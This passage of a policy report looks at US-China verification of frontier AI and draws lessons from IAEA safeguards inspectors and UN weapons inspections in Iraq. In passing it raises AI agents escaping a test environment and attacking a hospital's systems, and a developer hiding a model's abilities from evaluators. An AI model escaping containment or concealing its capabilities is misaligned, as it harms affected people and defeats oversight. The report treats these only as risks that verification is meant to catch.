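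The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does broader research. In July 2025 it published tests of leading models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and deception. It found that some models exceeded its early-warning levels but none crossed its "red lines". Tencent and Alibaba also publish safety research, but they don't say in their articles how many people test their own models before release.

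The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, represents many of these institutions abroad. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Because the association is a network, a foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test with China would probably work with one of its members.

China ranks second in the number of safety articles published, but article counts are weak evidence of depth. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) judges that technical research on frontier AI safety is well established in the United States and newer in China. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, but gives no staff numbers or test results to support the comparison. The Peking example fits it, since the team was improving a method that researchers at OpenAI and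 DeepMind had introduced in 2017. The Fudan and Shanghai tests show that Chinese teams can look for the right dangers, but not whether those teams could uncover the full abilities of a model whose developer wanted it to look weak.

Sheehan doesn't expect the American lead to last automatically, because Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing power. China also has more experience with compulsory testing, since its regulators require developers to register and test their models, whereas AISI has to ask for access. However, the early Chinese rules were mainly about controlling information online, and officials who know how to check a chatbot for forbidden content don't necessarily know how to check it for hacking skills.

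Many Chinese safety researchers already know their American counterparts' methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country. That should make it easier for the two sides to understand each other's tests, but it also makes them more likely to overlook the same things.

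### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the present talks date from President Trump's visit to Beijing two years later. On 19 May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed out that the US government issued no matching statement at first.

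Both governments left the AI talks mainly to their trade negotiators, according to a Fudan University analysis that cites Reuters. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that these officials held the first AI session during trade talks in September. Trade negotiators meet often, so the AI talks are less likely to lapse, but the negotiators would need to bring evaluators to discuss how to test a model.

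On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). During President Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold another round of their AI dialogue in November, according to *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

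*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Xinhua and ABC News, 2026) reports terms from that visit, none of which provides for verification. The incident channel relies on each government to report its own accidents. If an American company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could use the channel to say that the attack was accidental and that the company had stopped it. Beijing would hear the explanation sooner, but would have no right to examine the model or the company's records.

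The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes working groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, which would also review incidents afterwards. Such groups would at least let the two countries' experts get to know one another before a crisis.

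The plan closest to verification is to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent expected the dialogue to include such an exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the two governments understood each other's tests, they would later find it easier to agree on what counts as a violation.

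At their meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Xiong doesn't mention verification or say whether the planned round of the dialogue took place. The two countries' understanding on military AI has no published means of verification. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

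IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, so each country should make its own AI safer while learning what the other is doing. In his view, an official who says that China takes a risk "very seriously" proves nothing, but a long technical conversation often reveals whether anyone has thought hard about it. Only experts could conduct such a conversation. It would help a country judge a rival's competence, but it could not establish whether the rival has kept a promise.

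### The Safe AI Forum's paper on verification

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a more ambitious paper by 12 Chinese and Western researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that the two countries could cooperate on more risks if each had better reason to believe the other was keeping its commitments. They look for lessons in past cooperation and ask how to turn broad aims into claims that can be checked.

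The aim that no developer should release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon must be made more specific before anyone can verify it. A checkable version might say that, before release, the developer ran an agreed test on a particular version of the model and that the model scored below 20 per cent. The other side can then ask whether the test took place, whether the tested model was the one released, and whether the score was accurate.

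Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to check such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. In the biological example, auditors could provide oversight by watching the test and questioning the staff who ran it. Doubts about the auditors' nationality and skill affect this approach the most, though auditors might notice if the developer had coached the model.

According to an article in Lawfare, cryptography lets one party prove to another the result of a computation on private data. An American developer could prove to Chinese officials that its secret model had scored 15 per cent on an agreed test, but not that the score reflected the model's full ability.

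Infrastructure could mean equipment that records what a data centre does. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps and strict controls on how information moves, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Such equipment might reveal that the developer had trained a second, undeclared model, which a proof about the first model would not cover, so the approaches work best together.

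Rivals have made comparable arrangements before. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly unarmed observation aircraft with standard sensors over one another's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or require the visitors to use one of its own. Under an AI agreement, the host country could similarly supply the computers for a test, while both sides approved the equipment that recorded the result. However, aircraft cameras were much easier to inspect than AI chips, and the photographs needed less interpretation than a model's answers.

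In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both sides gained from avoiding an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. An AI company could similarly share a technique for stopping agents from escaping a test environment. But a recipient can accept a rival's safety technique without showing that it uses it, so this precedent supports cooperation on safety more than verification.

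Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both trust. Designing the equipment together would reduce the risk of a hidden backdoor and give both countries people who know how it works. The paper commits neither government to any of this. Shih and colleagues say that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and talks with officials and companies.

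### Which research can rivals share?

Joint safety research could spread the knowledge that an agreement was meant to restrict. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks: the research might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared equipment.

RLHF illustrates the first risk, because it makes models both safer and more useful. But Sheehan argues that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

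Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research and find that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. The next table applies their four risks to two invented projects. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Risk | Designing a network tap together | Designing a test for biological-weapons skills together |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing dangerous abilities | Low: a tap does not improve a model | Medium: a developer could train its model on the test |
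| Helping a rival catch up | Low | Medium: the weaker side learns the stronger side's methods |
| Exposing secrets | Medium: engineers learn how data centres move information | High: good questions may contain weapons knowledge |
| Opportunity for harm | High: a hidden flaw could leak a company's models | Low: each side can run the test on its own computers |

The tap has risks, but engineers can look for and fix the main one before anyone installs it, whereas knowledge about weapons can't be taken back once a rival has learned it. That is a good reason to begin with equipment, and it means that the evaluators, the scarcest experts, would have the least to share.

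Existing rules would apply even to the safer research. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the US export control list, which includes encryption software. Verification equipment would almost certainly use encryption, so a joint team might need a licence, or at least legal advice, before exchanging code.

The Bucknall paper lists 22 authors, all affiliated with institutions in North America or Europe, or with the Safe AI Forum. Chinese researchers might rank the four risks differently. A country that believes it is behind has less reason to fear helping its rival catch up, and may worry more about a backdoor in American equipment. The later Safe AI Forum paper includes Chinese authors, but it is not a wholly independent second opinion because Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers.

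### Could the two powers check each other?

The American and Chinese governments each want to know whether the other is cheating, and if they inspected each other, neither would have to rely on experts from a supposedly neutral country. Mutual inspection can work between former rivals, as it has for Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear facilities. But the arrangement would be unequal if one side were much better at finding violations.

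Suppose an American team had a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation on each visit, and a Chinese team had a 60 per cent chance. The Chinese team could make up the difference with three visits, since 1 − 0.4³ is about 0.94. But this works only if the team misses violations by chance. If it doesn't know how to get a model to show a certain ability, the third visit will fail for the same reason as the first. Chinese negotiators might still demand extra visits, and American negotiators would probably object to unequal numbers.

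American inspectors may be less skilled than Chinese ones at checking the other side's chips. Chinese engineers have worked with Nvidia's chips for years, while American engineers have had less reason to learn about Chinese ones, though they may soon need to. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Bessent saw few Chinese orders for it as China tried to develop its own.

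An unfamiliar chip makes it harder to calculate the size of a training run. For example, 10,000 Chinese chips that can each perform 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 20 per cent of their top speed, and about 2.5 × 10²⁵ at 40 per cent. A limit of 2 × 10²⁵ would allow the first run but not the second, so American inspectors would need to know the chip well enough to tell which had taken place. They could measure its speed themselves if China gave them a few chips to test.

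Export controls give China another reason to refuse a count of its chips. A complete register of Chinese data centres would help the United States confirm a limit on training, but it would also show how many restricted chips had reached China and where they were, which Washington could use to close the supply route. An incident channel can easily leave out export controls, but an agreement that counts chips would have to settle what inspectors may report about a chip's origin. They might record its computing power but not its serial number, though that would make it harder to notice if someone moved the same chip between sites.

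Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the leading American models are closed. An agreement that opened both countries' models equally would therefore give China more new information than it gave the United States. The United States might want something in return, such as access to models that Chinese companies had not yet released.

Neither government is likely to grant such access casually. The White House interrupted even Britain's access to new American models for 17 days. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities difficult in the near term. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have defended the AI talks partly because the talks offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.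 Chinese officials who read that argument may wonder whether an American evaluator has come to verify a claim or to study a weakness.

Travel is a more ordinary obstacle. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. An agreement could guarantee visas for inspectors, but either government could still stop its best researchers from serving if it feared they would reveal secrets or not come home. Its inspection team would then be less skilled than the country's publications suggest.

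Mutual checking looks most promising for a limit on computation, because both countries have capable hardware engineers and can repeat most of the measurements. It looks less promising for tests of dangerous abilities, where China may have less experience and both governments have more to hide. Training more evaluators would help with any lack of experience, but it might make the secrecy problem worse, since skilled evaluators can learn more from what they see during an inspection.

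### Where this leaves other countries

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would have the United States and China lead the coalition that restricts AI training. Even if the two could check each other perfectly, other countries might still be left uninformed. Those countries would also have less reason to trust a joint U.S.–China verdict if a model mainly threatened, say, Brazilian banks.

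The two governments disagree about how much say other countries should have. When asked in September whether dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump restated American opposition to global rules while in Shenzhen. China has also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Such a partnership could give a country access to Chinese experts, but the country would still be relying on one of the two powers to assess the other.

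Some third countries would host inspections as well as observe them. Chinese companies have rented computing power in overseas data centres, which is why the US Commerce Department extended its chip restrictions to those sites in November. A limit on Chinese training runs would be easy to evade if inspectors could visit only China. The host government would have to admit American and Chinese inspectors to a data centre that might also hold its own citizens' data, and it would want to know what they were copying. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical skills for verification. A host country could start with a few hardware engineers who could accompany the inspectors, examine their equipment and repeat the count.

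## The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors

A country that did not want American or Chinese engineers copying records in its data centres might admit inspectors from an international body instead. The IAEA has employed such inspectors since the 1960s. They apply safeguards, a system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, to check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The agency recruits widely, but a country can refuse any inspector, and a small group of member states supplies much of the specialist equipment and knowledge.

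### How many inspectors there are and what they cost

According to the IAEA, its Department of Safeguards has roughly 870 people, including about 275 inspectors who regularly visit nuclear sites. The rest include analysts, technicians and laboratory staff. Journalists often give higher numbers. *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* in heise online gives 350, and *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) in Pearls and Irritations gives 800, a figure that probably includes nearly the whole department.

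The IAEA published both field days and costs for 2023.

| Safeguards in 2023 | |
|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations | 1,367 |
| Verifications in the field | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 |
| Regular budget | €162 million |
| Voluntary contributions | €28 million |
| Staff | 848, from 95 countries |

If there were 275 inspectors that year, each spent an average of 52 days in the field. The IAEA's count of field days includes travel and rest, so 40 to 50 days of actual inspection per person would be a fairly demanding target for an AI verification body.

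The two budgets together come to about €13,300 per field day, or €61,000 per verification. Sending one more inspector would cost far less, because the budgets also cover laboratories, analysts in Vienna and equipment that monitors sites between visits. In 2023 the agency had 1,376 cameras at nuclear facilities and received data remotely from 165 of them.

The workload has changed little since. The IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verifications at over 1,380 facilities and locations in 2024. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

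### How the IAEA recruits

Article VII.D of the agency's statute, which appears in the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), sets the hiring rule. The paramount aim is to hire people of "the highest standards of efficiency, technical competence, and integrity". Subject to that, the agency must pay due regard to members' contributions and to recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible".

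If a Kenyan and a French candidate are equally good, the agency can choose the Kenyan because it employs fewer Kenyans than French people, but the rule favours the French candidate if she is clearly better. No country has a quota or a ceiling, unlike on the UN's AI panel.

Between June 2023 and June 2025 the IAEA received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy. People from developing countries sent 53.8 per cent of them and received 46.3 per cent of the 175 appointments, which made them about three-quarters as likely to get a job as applicants from elsewhere. The data don't show whether qualifications, the selectors' preferences or something else explains the gap. About 90 per cent of the applications from developing countries came from just 44 of the 122 developing member states.

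The agency is short of staff despite having so many applicants. Over the same two years, 249 people left regular professional posts, and by June 2025, 199 of 1,335 posts were vacant. The agency had delayed some recruitment because of its budget.

### Where the professional staff come from

The IAEA lists its 1,136 regular professional staff by nationality. The six largest groups make up a third of the total.

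| Nationality | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 98 | 8.6% |
| France | 69 | 6.1% |
| Austria | 62 | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 5.4% |
| Italy | 44 | 3.9% |
| Russia | 44 | 3.9% |
| All others | 758 | 66.7% |

Austria's share is large because the headquarters is in Vienna. Developing countries account for 397 people, or 34.9 per cent, up from 32.4 per cent two years earlier.

The United States and China, which pay the most, provide 45 per cent of the budget, according to Pearls and Irritations, but their 137 nationals hold only 12 per cent of these jobs. By the agency's own method, which compares staff with budget contributions, North America is 31 people short and the Far East is 52 short.

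The concentration index is about 0.03 for the IAEA's professional staff, compared with 0.53 for the nine large AI safety organisations. If a country objected to every American, 91 per cent of the IAEA's professional staff would still be acceptable.

The staffing report does not separate inspectors from other professionals. The 1,136 professionals it counts include people who work on cancer treatment, agriculture and reactor safety, and its table leaves out staff paid from voluntary contributions. The inspectors' nationalities could therefore be more or less varied than those of the agency as a whole. The table also does not show how many people of each nationality know how a uranium enrichment plant works, knowledge that became important in Iran.

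### From the classroom to a nuclear site

New inspectors take a six-month introductory course with ten modules. Eleven people completed it in the year to June 2025, and another 11 started in March 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). An AI verification body would need 28 classes of 11 to train 300 inspectors.

Inspectors do much of their practical training outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear plants that member states make available. There they learn to prepare for an inspection, carry it out and write it up. Classrooms can't easily replace these plants, so the agency depends on governments that have suitable facilities and are willing to lend them.

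Before a trained inspector can work in a country, the IAEA's Board of Governors must approve her and the country must accept her. Once the board has approved her, the director general proposes her to the countries she might visit. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a country receives her name, nationality and qualifications and has 30 days to reply. Many countries have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access. Under that protocol, a country that does not object within three months is considered to have accepted the inspector.

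A country can object to an inspector when the IAEA first proposes them or at any later time, and the standard agreement does not require the country to give a reason. The IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board.

For a routine inspection, the agency normally gives 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. It can also make some visits without notice. The host country may send officials to accompany the inspectors, provided the officials don't delay them. The inspectors compare the operator's records with the material they can see and measure, check seals for tampering, and take samples.

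### From a sample to a finding

Some nuclear plants process powders and liquids, which nobody can count like fuel rods. Inspectors there check whether the quantities add up:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If measurements find 504 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. That is less than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb, but it would still matter. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 kg, measurement error alone would produce a gap of 6 kg or more, in either direction, about 5 per cent of the time. The analysts would want an explanation, but they could not conclude from the gap alone that somebody had stolen plutonium.

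Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because work with uranium leaves tiny particles that can reveal what a plant has been making. The agency has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and can call on 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and at the European Commission. The countries include the United States, China, Russia and Brazil. The agency tests the laboratories' accuracy by comparing their results. It also sends out environmental samples under code numbers, so a laboratory that wanted to protect or incriminate a particular country would not know which result to falsify.

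In Vienna, a group of specialists evaluates each country by comparing its declarations with inspection results, samples, satellite images and public information. Committees review the group's report, and each year separate teams re-examine the evaluations of selected countries. The director general then reports the agency's conclusions to the Board.

Several people have a chance to catch a colleague's mistake or bias, but they all work for the IAEA, which restricts confidential safeguards information to staff who need it. A government on the agency's Board of Governors may therefore have to judge a finding without seeing all the evidence, even if many of its citizens work for the agency.

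For 2024, the IAEA reached conclusions about 175 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards. It could not do so for the other 15 because they still had an old form of agreement that suspends many of the agency's inspection rights, a problem that better-trained inspectors would not have solved.

### Iran's exclusion of experienced inspectors in 2023

On 16 September 2023 Iran, which had recently excluded one IAEA inspector, told the agency that it was withdrawing its approval of several other experienced inspectors. Diplomats told reporters that about eight inspectors had lost their approval in all and that they were French and German. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, described them as some of the agency's leading experts on enrichment. He said Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

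Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the proportion of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. A power reactor usually needs a few per cent and a bomb about 90. Engineers connect the centrifuges in groups called cascades, and the connections affect how highly the plant can enrich the gas. In January 2023, during an unannounced visit to Iran's underground plant at Fordow, the IAEA found that Iran had connected two cascades differently from what it had declared. Samples from the plant contained particles enriched to nearly 84 per cent, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations.

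A new inspector can count centrifuges and collect samples, but she would find it harder to notice an unusual pipe or to know that an operator had explained it differently a year earlier. When the agency lost the inspectors, it kept its written records of past visits but could no longer send the people who knew these plants best.

Iran argued that the safeguards agreement gave it the right to exclude inspectors, and pointed out that it still accepted more than 100 others. Its foreign ministry said the United States, Britain, France and Germany had misused the IAEA's Board for political purposes. Days earlier, those four countries had led a call for Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites.

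Grossi accepted that the agreement formally allowed Iran's decision but condemned the way Iran had used this right, because the decision seriously damaged the agency's ability to inspect. Iran's legal case is strong, since the agreement has no exception for experts. Its argument about numbers is weaker, because 100 inspectors with little experience of enrichment do not replace eight who have a lot.

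Iran had used nationality to choose inspectors before. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed to approve 130 to 150 inspectors and generally to accept people from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. This excluded Americans, but the IAEA recruited widely enough to carry out the inspections with other staff. Wide recruitment helped much less in 2023, when Iran excluded a small group with a rare skill.

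If Iran mainly wanted to retaliate against European governments, a Brazilian or South African enrichment expert would probably have kept Iran's approval, and training more experts from countries like these would have reduced the damage. If Iran wanted less scrutiny of its centrifuges, it could have excluded her too. Iran may have had both aims, since the inspectors' reported nationalities fit retaliation and the loss of so many enrichment experts fits a wish for less scrutiny.

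In November 2024 Grossi held talks in Tehran and visited the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz (IAEA 2024). Iran agreed during the talks to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists staff expertise on centrifuge plants among the capabilities for which the agency seeks outside support.

War then reduced the IAEA's access far more than the dispute over inspectors had. The agency withdrew all its inspectors for safety reasons after Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 (IAEA, 2026). A year later, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Grossi believed an interim peace accord entitled inspectors to return, while Iranian officials said key sites would stay closed until a final deal. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9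 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. It had not told the IAEA how much had survived or where it was. As of September 2026, inspections were continuing at the Bushehr power plant, according to Pearls and Irritations, but inspectors were still waiting to return to other facilities.

### The traineeship for developing countries

Since 1983 the IAEA has run a traineeship to produce more qualified candidates from developing countries for its inspectorate or for their national nuclear authorities. It particularly seeks people from countries with little or no nuclear industry, who would otherwise have few places to learn the work.

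The next safeguards traineeship class begins in February 2027 and lasts about eight months, according to the IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme*. The 2024 class lasted nine months, and the IAEA's *Safeguards training* lists the length as ten months. Trainees study nuclear physics, radiation protection, the fuel cycle and safeguards procedures, mainly in Vienna but also at nuclear facilities in member states.

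Applicants need a nomination from their government, a degree in a relevant subject and good English. Two years' work experience or postgraduate study helps. A committee considers their education, technical experience, age and English, and prefers people from countries that have few IAEA staff or whose nuclear industry is absent, small or growing. The nomination requirement gives governments considerable influence over who becomes an inspector, and a government could use it to exclude a talented engineer it distrusts.

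The IAEA has up to nine places for trainees in 2027. Each trainee receives about €3,000 for the first month and €2,050 a month after that, or roughly €17,400 over eight months, plus flights and health insurance. The IAEA asks trainees not to bring their families.

Four of the eight trainees in 2024 came from African countries: Rwanda, Togo, Namibia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The others came from Jordan, Kuwait, Thailand and the Philippines. The IAEA reports that the programme had trained 191 people from 75 countries by mid-2025, but it does not report how many became inspectors. If half had, the programme would have supplied slightly more than two inspectors a year.

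The traineeship does not guarantee a job at the IAEA, and both the trainee and the nominating government must acknowledge this in writing. Graduates who want to work there have to apply and compete with everyone else. The agency also expects trainees to take their skills home. A Rwandan who returns to Kigali to run her country's nuclear material accounts is a success for the programme, but she does not make the inspectorate more diverse.

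Richer countries can also pay for their young professionals to gain experience at the agency. Sixteen members, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Saudi Arabia, have agreements to fund junior professional officers. They funded 57 in the two years to June 2025, the same number as seven classes of the traineeship. These officers work throughout the IAEA, not only in safeguards, but what they learn about the organisation should help them compete for permanent posts.

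A newer scheme, TechTrack, might help correct this imbalance. The IAEA hopes to create up to 20 junior technical posts in safeguards, depending on how much it receives in voluntary contributions. People of more than 100 nationalities have applied.

### Support for national authorities

The IAEA also trains the officials who account for each country's nuclear material. In the year to June 2025, it trained more than 358 people from 147 countries, an average of fewer than three per country. More than 14,800 people had registered on its online learning platform.

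COMPASS, which began in 2020, gives a few countries more intensive help. Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined the cycle that started in January 2024. Over the following year and a half, the work included reviews of safeguards regulations, national training courses and a mock inspection. Eighteen partners, including Russia and the United States, supported it.

Accurate national records make inspections more efficient. An official in Accra who keeps them can answer in an hour a question that might otherwise take an inspector several days. This skill does much less to help Ghana judge a finding about Iran, because accounting for one's own nuclear material requires different skills from interpreting particles from another country's enrichment plant. Similarly, under an AI agreement, a government might learn to register every chip in its territory and still have nobody who could assess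 a report on a foreign model.

### What richer members provide

The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but the agency depends heavily on voluntary help for new methods and equipment. Twenty-three countries and the European Commission run support programmes that provide money, equipment, research, training sites and experts. In mid-2025 these programmes covered 281 tasks.

Germany supplied new software for a hand-held radiation detector, and the United States provided a system that measures uranium in storage cylinders without an inspector present. Sweden and Finland helped test a robot that checks spent fuel in cooling ponds, and an Australian programme developed software to help it work by itself. Most of the countries with support programmes are wealthy, but Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa also have them.

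Some of the experts whom members provide are "cost-free", meaning the IAEA does not pay their salaries. UN inspections in Iraq relied much more heavily on this form of secondment. Cost-free experts can quickly supply skills that the agency lacks, but the donor government decides which skills to pay for.

Outside experts also help shape the agency's methods. To decide how closely to watch a country, the IAEA estimates how long the country would need to make material for a bomb by each possible route. It checks a route that would take less than two years more intensively than one that would take five. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define the hypothetical secret plant on which the agency bases some of these estimates. They came from Europe, Russia, the United States, Canada and Brazil, and none came from Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. Few of the countries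 the estimates apply to helped produce them, though the estimates may still be sound.

Important work that relies on voluntary contributions can lack secure funding. The IAEA reported that in 2024 it cost €9.8 million a year to verify Iran's commitments under the 2015 deal and its additional protocol, and that voluntary contributions covered €4.5 million of that. In August the agency had enough pledges to last only until early December.

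The regular budget isn't secure either. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency might be unable to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon. Pearls and Irritations blames late payments, particularly by the United States and China, and argues that voluntary funding can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities. Members lose their vote only when they are more than two years in arrears, so a large contributor can strain the agency's budget by paying late and still keep its vote.

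### Does the IAEA still depend on a few countries' intelligence?

The agency recruits from many countries but still relies on intelligence from member states. In 2011 it published an account of suspected weapons research in Iran and said that more than ten member states had given it information. Iran dismissed much of the evidence as forged. Analysts from countries such as Argentina or Egypt could check whether the documents were consistent with one another and with the agency's own records, but they could not question the spies who had obtained them.

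The IAEA can sometimes check a government's tip by collecting its own evidence. In 2018 Israel publicly accused Iran of storing nuclear material at a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the following year, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium in them. Other governments no longer had to rely on Israel's word that nuclear material had been there, although Israel had still chosen which building to draw attention to.

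Commercial satellites have made the agency somewhat less dependent on governments to find suspicious sites. The agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025, up from 1,768 in 2023. The images can show a new building or a road to a tunnel, but not what people inside are planning.

An AI verification body could likewise visit a data centre after a tip from American or Chinese intelligence, but confirming what had happened inside might be harder. Uranium particles can survive an attempt to clean a building, whereas a data centre's operator could wipe or remove the storage drives before the inspectors arrived. Unless the body already had trustworthy records from the site, other governments might have only the intelligence agency's account of what the computers had been doing.

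## United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991–2003

The ceasefire terms after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and supervise their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. The IAEA hires its own inspectors, but UNSCOM had to borrow them from governments.

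UNSCOM got rid of most of the weapons, but its credibility collapsed in 1999, when newspapers reported that American intelligence agencies had used its inspections to spy on Iraq. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), employed its own staff. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons in 2002–2003, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

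### Why UNSCOM borrowed its staff

Many of the people involved expected UNSCOM to finish within about a year, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, which covers both commissions. UNSCOM had a team in Iraq within two months. It had no approved budget, so governments lent it inspectors, headquarters staff, aircraft and equipment. This let UNSCOM start quickly, but almost all its staff stayed on their own governments' payrolls.

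A proper budget would have solved only part of the problem, because few people had ever produced chemical or biological agents in bulk or loaded them into weapons, and those people came from very few countries. By October 1991 Britain had supplied staff for 16 of the first 19 UN and IAEA inspections, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament.

Many governments sent their best experts at first and less experienced ones later. An inspector who knew a factory well was often unavailable for the next visit, so a newcomer had to learn about it from the beginning. Chief inspectors got three days of training in Bahrain, and everyone else learned on the job.

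UNSCOM also needed other countries' intelligence. Iraq made false declarations, hid some weapons and secretly destroyed others along with the records, so inspectors could not rely on what it had declared. UNSCOM had no satellites or spies of its own, so governments gave it satellite images and explained what they showed, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane.

### What UNSCOM found and destroyed

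In March 1999 a panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim reviewed UNSCOM's results. The table gives the main figures from *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999).

| Weapons | Destroyed or accounted for | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 817 of 819 imported missiles | Seven Iraqi-made missiles and 50 conventional warheads |
| Chemical | More than 88,000 munitions, 600 tonnes of agents and about 4,000 tonnes of ingredients | 550 mustard-gas shells, 500 bombs and the extent of work on the nerve agent VX |
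| Biological | The main factory, equipment from three other sites and 22 tonnes of growth media | The scope of the whole programme |

Iraq had melted down parts of its home-made missile engines, so UNSCOM tried to account for them by estimating their original weight and comparing it with the weight of the metal ingots and scrap Iraq showed it. The two weights roughly matched.

The chemical figures depended partly on Iraq's declarations, which UNSCOM had not fully verified. If Iraq declared 100 shells and inspectors saw 100 destroyed, the account would balance even if Iraq had made 120. UNSCOM had particular reason to worry about this because Iraq had hidden the full extent of its biological programme until 1995, four years after inspections began.

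The panel nevertheless concluded that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programmes. The panel was not fully independent, because its members included UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer.

### How many inspectors were American?

In 1997 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that Americans had made up 44 per cent of UNSCOM's officers in 1996 and 32 per cent of its workers so far in 1997, according to Inter Press Service. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, gave much lower figures.

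| Who counts | Americans | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
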